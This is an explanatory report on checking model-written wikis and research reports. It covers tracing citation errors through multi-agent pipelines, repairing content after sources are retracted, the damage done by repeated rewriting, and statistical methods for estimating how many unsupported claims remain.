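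| Error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The support comes partly from an input without a citation |
| Uncited output | The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence carries over only some of the citations it needs |

For each faulty sentence in the final report, the method first checks the orchestrator's work. If it finds no error there, it checks the agent that supplied the information, and continues backward until it finds an error or reaches a source document. GPT-5 mini makes the judgments. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as human annotators 76 percent of the time.

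The researchers applied the method to three open-source systems, with 20 research questions each.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model than the other two orchestrators, which may explain its many hallucinations. The second column of percentages probably overstates the orchestrators' responsibility. The search works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so if a note was wrong and the orchestrator also dropped its citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted. In AI-Q, the agents that wrote the notes made mistakes in 70.8 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9 percent for the orchestrator.

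Systems often made errors when combining notes. Missing citations alone accounted for 48 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors. In one case, a note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the report paraphrased the note without the citation. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open, instead of the documents behind them. By contrast, agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of sentences.

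Errors also passed through agents whose text matched the notes they were given. One agent invented commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator rewrote the commands as a vaguer statement and kept the citation. Its statement matched the first agent's note, so checking that step alone would not have revealed the error.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions.

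| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Orchestrator told not to use uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |
| Notes replaced with excerpts from the cited pages | 69.7% | 94.1% |

The gain in recall of about five points is uncertain because the standard errors are between three and four points. The improvement in precision with original excerpts is clearer, and it supports giving the writer evidence records instead of another model's notes.

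### When a source is corrected or retracted

Dependency records also make it possible to update a wiki without reading all of it again. The idea is much older than language models. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces it to truth-maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979. Such a system stores the reasons for each belief and revises the belief when those reasons change. For a compiled wiki, the procedure could be:

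1. Freeze the new version of the source and keep the old one. Mark the old version as corrected or retracted.
2. Compare the two versions and list the evidence records that changed or lost their quotation. For a retraction, list all of the source's records.
3. Find every statement that depends on those records, directly or through other statements. Add any statements that failed earlier checks and still await repair.
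4. Recheck each statement against the sources that still stand, then keep, correct or remove it.
5. Rerun the checks for numbers, citations and overreach on every changed page, and log the results.

The third step must follow indirect links as well as direct ones. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program that did so found every affected statement in two tests, including those that a search of only immediate dependents missed. But the tests supplied correct dependency records, which a real wiki may lack.

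Suppose a correction to the example paper changes B's score on the third seed from 87.0 to 84.6. B's mean is then (84.0 + 85.5 + 84.6) / 3 = 84.7.

| Statement in the wiki | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B's mean | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| B's lead over A | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Relative reduction in errors | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| B's mean is higher than A's | True | True |
| B's worst run beat A's best | True | True |

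All five statements depend on the corrected score, but two of them are still true, so deleting all five would lose sound information. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured how much work a system can save by recalculating only the conclusions that a change makes wrong. In a controlled test, this approach needed 44 to 57 percent fewer recalculations and was almost as accurate as an ideal system. The savings were modest on more realistic chains of lookups, where nearly every dependent conclusion became wrong. The method doesn't yet cover free prose, so for a wiki it is safer to recheck every statement that depends on a changed one.

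#### Removing a retracted paper

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) tested retractions on a network of facts and summaries that a model had built from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of which came from retracted papers. Deleting just the facts extracted directly from those papers reduced the share of searches that returned something that had lost its basis only from 32.2 percent to 28.0 percent. The remaining unsupported material was in conclusions and summaries.

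Rebuilding everything and comparing the results did not work either, because the model's ordinary variation hid the effect of the retraction. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

Choudhary instead had the model record the support for each item as it created the item. The record lists alternative sets of evidence, each of which should be enough on its own. When a source is withdrawn, the item is kept if at least one set contains nothing from that source. For example, if either of two papers is enough to show that B beats A, the claim is kept when one of them is retracted. A program can check the whole network this way in milliseconds.

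The model's lists were not always right. To test them, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Predictions based on one list for a whole summary were wrong about two thirds of the time, nearly always because they kept a summary that should have been removed. A set that supported one sentence was enough to keep all the others. With a list for each sentence, the predictions were right for all the affected sentences after the retractions and for 88 percent after a second kind of deletion. The retraction test involved only seven summaries, or 62 sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain.

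This test shows what the model would still write, which can include material from its training data. A statement that passes the test still needs to be checked against the remaining sources.

### Why small edits are safer than rewriting

Each time a model rewrites a whole page to make it read smoothly after an update, it can introduce errors into any sentence, including those that the update didn't affect. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, showed this with small models that translated texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrecked a car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. Texts that went through French changed much more slowly.

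A more recent experiment is closer to maintaining a wiki. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for pairs of edits, the second reversing the first. For example, one pair split an account book by expense type and then merged it again. A perfect editor would return the original document, so any difference was an error. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content.

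About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional edits that lowered the score by at least ten points, while many other edits were almost perfect. The same three models scored 94 to 97 out of 100 after two edits, so a person who reviewed only the first few could easily miss the problem. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4 on those of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

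These edits reorganized whole documents, which is harder than correcting one number, so a wiki should deteriorate more slowly. The models date from early 2026 or before, and scores were rising fast, with OpenAI's models going from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. But a stronger model doesn't improve every kind of rewriting. In a small test in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), replacing an old 8-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped one system keep more details in its summaries. In another system, which extracts facts, the same change raised the average number of invented figures per stored memory from 25.6 to 32.4.

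Rewriting can also drop a fact without first altering it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one line about a favorite skincare brand in a summary that a model rewrote after every session. The line started near the middle and had moved almost to the end by the thirtieth session. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the system cut off the end, including that line.

A program can prevent most of this damage by letting the model change only the sentences on the list of affected statements and copying everything else from the previous version. Giving a model editing tools is not enough, since in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, four models did about six points worse on average when they could read and write files and run code. When a page needs a full rewrite, the model should start from the evidence records instead of the old prose, and a program should list every number,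 condition and citation that differs between the old and new versions.

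## Estimating how many inventions remain

Some inventions will get past all of these checks, and the number of errors a verifier caught doesn't show how many it missed. To estimate how many remain, people have to compare a random sample of the finished text, including claims that no program flagged, with the sources. The examples below use a wiki with 2,000 numeric claims.

### Choosing what to count

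The faulty four-sentence summary of the example paper has a different error rate for each unit.

| Unit | Total | Unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Numeric claim | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a review of methods for detecting hallucinations, that the denominator of an error rate depends on the rules for splitting text into claims. In one example, the same detector output scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the unit is a character, word, name or sentence. The owner should therefore choose the unit before anyone looks at the sample, and decide how to count claims that the source only partly supports.

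Sampling each type of claim separately also helps, because the types differ in how often they are wrong and how much harm an error does. If the wiki has 100 drug doses, 900 benchmark scores and 1,000 background figures, people could check 100 of each, which would cover every dose.

| Type | Claims | Unsupported, of 100 checked | Each checked claim represents | Estimated unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
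| Drug doses | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benchmark scores | 900 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Background figures | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 2,000 | 6 of 300 | | 47 |

Errors make up 2 percent of the sample but an estimated 2.4 percent of the wiki (47 of 2,000), because the sample underrepresents the benchmark scores, where errors were most common.

People should label the claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, since they may look less carefully at a number that a program has approved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept their checker's verdicts in a separate file that nobody opened during labelling. A second person should independently label part of the sample, as one did in their study for 48 of the 72 numbers in the final set.

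### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose people check a simple random sample of 300 claims and find no inventions. If a share r of all claims were unsupported, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when r is 0.0099, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent, or 20 of the 2,000 claims. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives about the same bound.) An exact calculation, which allows for the 300 claims already checked, gives 18.

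If the sample contains six inventions, the best estimate is 2 percent, or 40 claims. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small counts, is:

`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

With p = 0.02, n = 300 and z = 1.96, it runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 percent, or 18 to 86 claims.

Both results assume that the people checking recognize every invention. If they catch only 80 percent of them, a clean sample gives an upper bound of about 1.2 percent, or 25 claims.

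#### Claims from the same page

Claims on one page often share a source, a parser and a model run, so one fault can make several of them wrong. For instance, if a parser drops a table's headings, every score taken from that table may be misattributed. In İlter's audit of references, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

Checking ten claims on each of 30 pages therefore usually gives less information than checking 300 claims drawn from the whole wiki. A rough correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of claims checked per page and c is the correlation between errors on the same page. With m = 10 and c = 0.2, the 300 claims give about as much information as 107 independent ones. The upper bound for a clean sample then rises from 1 percent to about 2.8 percent, or 55 claims.

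Drawing individual claims at random from a complete list avoids this problem for the existing wiki, even if its errors are clustered. Clustering still matters for predicting the error rate on future pages.

When people do check whole pages, a program can calculate the interval with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws pages from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original sample, and recalculates the error rate each time. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of these rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes such a bootstrap, with 10,000 repetitions over 82 papers. The method is useless for a sample with no errors, because every redrawn sample will have none either.

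### How reliable the human labels are

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists label claims from model-written research reports, which answered questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and specialists working alone labeled only 60.8 percent of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 test claims were planted errors, most of the specialists' mistakes were probably accepting false claims. The task was harder than checking a wiki against its stored sources, because the specialists had to search the wider literature.

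The researchers then revised disputed labels in rounds.

1. An agent judged each claim and gave its evidence.
2. If the agent disagreed with the current label, a specialist compared its evidence with the reasons recorded for the label.
3. The specialist changed the label only if the agent's evidence was stronger.
4. The revised labels and reasons became the new version, which a stronger agent challenged in the next round.

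After three rounds, 90.9 percent of the test labels were right. In the first round, specialists adopted the agent's right answer on 22.4 percent of the test claims, rejected its wrong answer on 13.3 percent, and were misled by it on 2.8 percent. No specialist found the right answer when both specialist and agent had started out wrong, which suggests that the improvement came from the agent's evidence and not simply from a second look.

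Checking only disagreements misses any error that the agent and the specialist share. For a wiki, it makes sense to collect blind labels first and then re-examine the disputed ones using the verifier's evidence.

#### Two reviewers and 240 claims

An audit of cited claims in a working system shows agreement more directly. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that a UK investment fund uses to assess startups. Two analysts independently compared 240 claims from 20 of the software's reports with the cited sources. They then discussed their disagreements, and a third person decided the cases they couldn't settle.

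| Final label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 202 | 84.2% |
| Partly supported | 22 | 9.2% |
| Not supported | 10 | 4.2% |
| Source not accessible | 6 | 2.5% |

The error rate is 4.2 percent if only unsupported claims count, and 13.3 percent if partly supported ones count too.

Before discussion, the analysts agreed on 223 claims, or 92.9 percent. But both labelled most claims as supported, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement here is 71.6 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.75.

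The analysts agreed much less often on the claims that matter most. Each called ten claims unsupported, but only seven of these were the same, so they agreed on 7 of the 13 claims that at least one of them called unsupported. An audit should report this figure as well as overall agreement.

The analysts work with the fund and could see the system's own labels, and the third person is one of the paper's authors. An independent, blind audit might find more errors than this one, which still led to corrections in 14 of the 20 reports.

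### Correcting for an imperfect verifier

A verifier can check all 2,000 claims, but the share it flags is not the same as the share that is unsupported. Suppose it flags 10 percent of the claims and, like Claude Opus 5.5 in the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, catches 64 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported ones.

Let f be the share flagged, s the share of unsupported claims caught, w the share of supported claims wrongly flagged, and r the true share of unsupported claims. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

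`f = s × r + w × (1 − r)`

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

`r = (f − w) / (s − w) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.64 − 0.05) = 0.085`

About 8.5 percent of the claims are therefore unsupported.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 108 | 92 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 61 | 1,739 | 1,800 |
| Total | 169 | 1,831 | 2,000 |

About 54 percent of the verifier's flags are right (108 of 200). If people correct all 108 correctly flagged claims, 61 unsupported claims remain among those the verifier passed.

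The estimate is much less certain than its 2,000 claims might make it seem, because s and w come from a small set of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a way to calculate an interval that includes this uncertainty. With the 53 unsupported and 158 supported numbers used to estimate the rates above, the interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent, or roughly 30 to 280 claims.

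Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, since most claims are supported. The estimate would be 11.5 percent if the verifier wrongly flagged 3 percent of supported claims instead of 5, and 3.6 percent if it wrongly flagged 8 percent. Labelling more supported claims would therefore narrow this interval the most.

#### When the correction fails

The difference s − w, known as Youden's J, measures how well the verifier separates the two kinds of claim. Here it is 0.59. If J is 0, the verifier flags both kinds equally often and the formula divides by zero. If J is small, slight errors in s or w produce large errors in the estimate. A negative estimate, which happens when f is less than w, means the rates don't fit the collection or chance has distorted one of them.

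Error rates measured in one setting may not apply in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a seemingly confident estimate that the better model is worse. The share of errors a judge catches also depends on which kinds of errors are present. Every error that Claude missed in the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues was a misattribution, so it would catch a smaller share in a wiki that contained only misattributions.

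A check can also flag nothing because it isn't connected to anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though people found 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge had noted suspected problems in 125, but the gate was never programmed to read those notes. If a check can't flag anything, f is 0 whatever the true error rate, so no formula can recover that rate from f. A test should therefore confirm that a known error stops a page from being published.

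### Two judges, two pass rates

Rerunning a verifier measures its consistency but can't reveal a bias that is present in every run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the agent-written papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6 of them on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions and questions, passed 12.

The two judges reached the same verdict on 22 papers. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra passed. On papers graded more than once, each judge repeated its own answer to at least 93 percent of the individual questions, whereas the two judges agreed with each other on 82.3 percent.

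The judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, finding the fewest failures in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones. Claude was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software, and nobody settled their disagreements by hand, so it's unclear from this test which judge was more accurate.

A limit such as "at most 2 percent flagged" has a fixed meaning only for a specific verifier. When the owner changes verifiers, anyone comparing the new results with the old ones first needs to measure the new verifier's error rates.

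### Planting errors to test the checks

Natural errors are often too rare to use for measuring what share of errors a verifier catches. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported, people would have to label about 2,500 claims to find 50 inventions. Planting 50 errors among verified claims in a copy of the wiki takes less work, as in the test suggested earlier for described experiments. The altered copy must stay separate from the wiki so no later run uses it as a source.

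It is difficult to make planted errors realistic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so easy that it couldn't distinguish between systems. On a harder set, the best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so adding a different verifier may be more useful than running the same one again.

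The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak did not count false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones.

Detection also depends on how obvious the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, detection generally rose as errors became more blatant, and three of the stronger systems caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports an extreme case for detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source. Their false-alarm rate was 0 percent when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, and 100 percent when the errors were plausible wrong answers written by ChatGPT. The paper calls the second set real errors, but Belikova and Rykov class that dataset as synthetic, so the contrast may be between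 crude and plausible planted errors, with natural errors still untested.

Planted errors should fit the sentences they go into. In *HalluPeer*, a test based on reviews of scientific papers, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) matched each error to the type of sentence, for example by changing numbers mainly in sentences about experiments. A detector trained only on these errors found every natural error that experts had marked in real reviews, though that doesn't show how many sentences without errors it also flagged. By contrast, the auditor in Nguyen and Bagci's ScientistCrew caught every planted overreach but only three of five natural ones.

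The best planted errors for a wiki imitate the inventions that people found in the random sample, in about the same proportions. Replacing a mean with the score from one seed is a better test than changing 85.5 to 855. The catch rate for planted errors will probably still be higher than for natural ones, which makes the wiki look better than it is. If a verifier caught 90 percent of planted errors but only 64 percent of natural ones, using the planted rate in the correction above would give 5.9 percent of claims unsupported (118 claims) instead of 8.5 percent (169 claims).

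### When to release the collection

One limit for the whole wiki would be too strict for background remarks and far too loose for drug doses. A better limit compares the cost of checking a claim with the cost of publishing an error. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is unsupported exceeds this break-even value:

`cost of a check / (share of errors the check catches × cost of an error)`

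In DealsFlow, analysts spent about nine and a half minutes verifying and correcting each report, or a little under a minute per cited claim. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 90 percent of errors. The error costs below are also assumptions, which each owner would need to replace with their own.

| Claim | Cost of an error | Break-even chance | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | $100,000 | 0.001% | Two people check every dose separately. A gap marker replaces any dose they can't confirm. |
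| Benchmark score | $50 | 2.2% | People check every flagged score. The 95% upper bound for the rest must be 2% or less. |
| Background remark | $10 | 11% | People check every flagged remark. The 95% upper bound for the rest must be 10% or less. |

Showing that doses meet their error limit would take a random sample of about 270,000 without an error, which is impractical. Benchmark scores need an error-free random sample of 149, and background remarks need one of 29. A larger sample can pass with a few errors. For example, three errors in 100 background remarks give an upper bound of 7.6 percent on the error rate.

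With the verifier from the earlier example, about 3.4 percent of unflagged claims are unsupported (61 of 1,800). If that rate held for both types of claim, the background remarks would meet their limit but the benchmark scores would not. The owner would then have to check every score or find a better verifier.

If a sample fails, the owner should find the cause, recheck the claims from the same run and draw a new sample. If the owner kept drawing samples without making repairs, a bad collection would eventually pass. When exactly 2 percent of the scores are wrong, a sample of 149 has a 5 percent chance of containing no errors, but ten such samples have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one with no errors.
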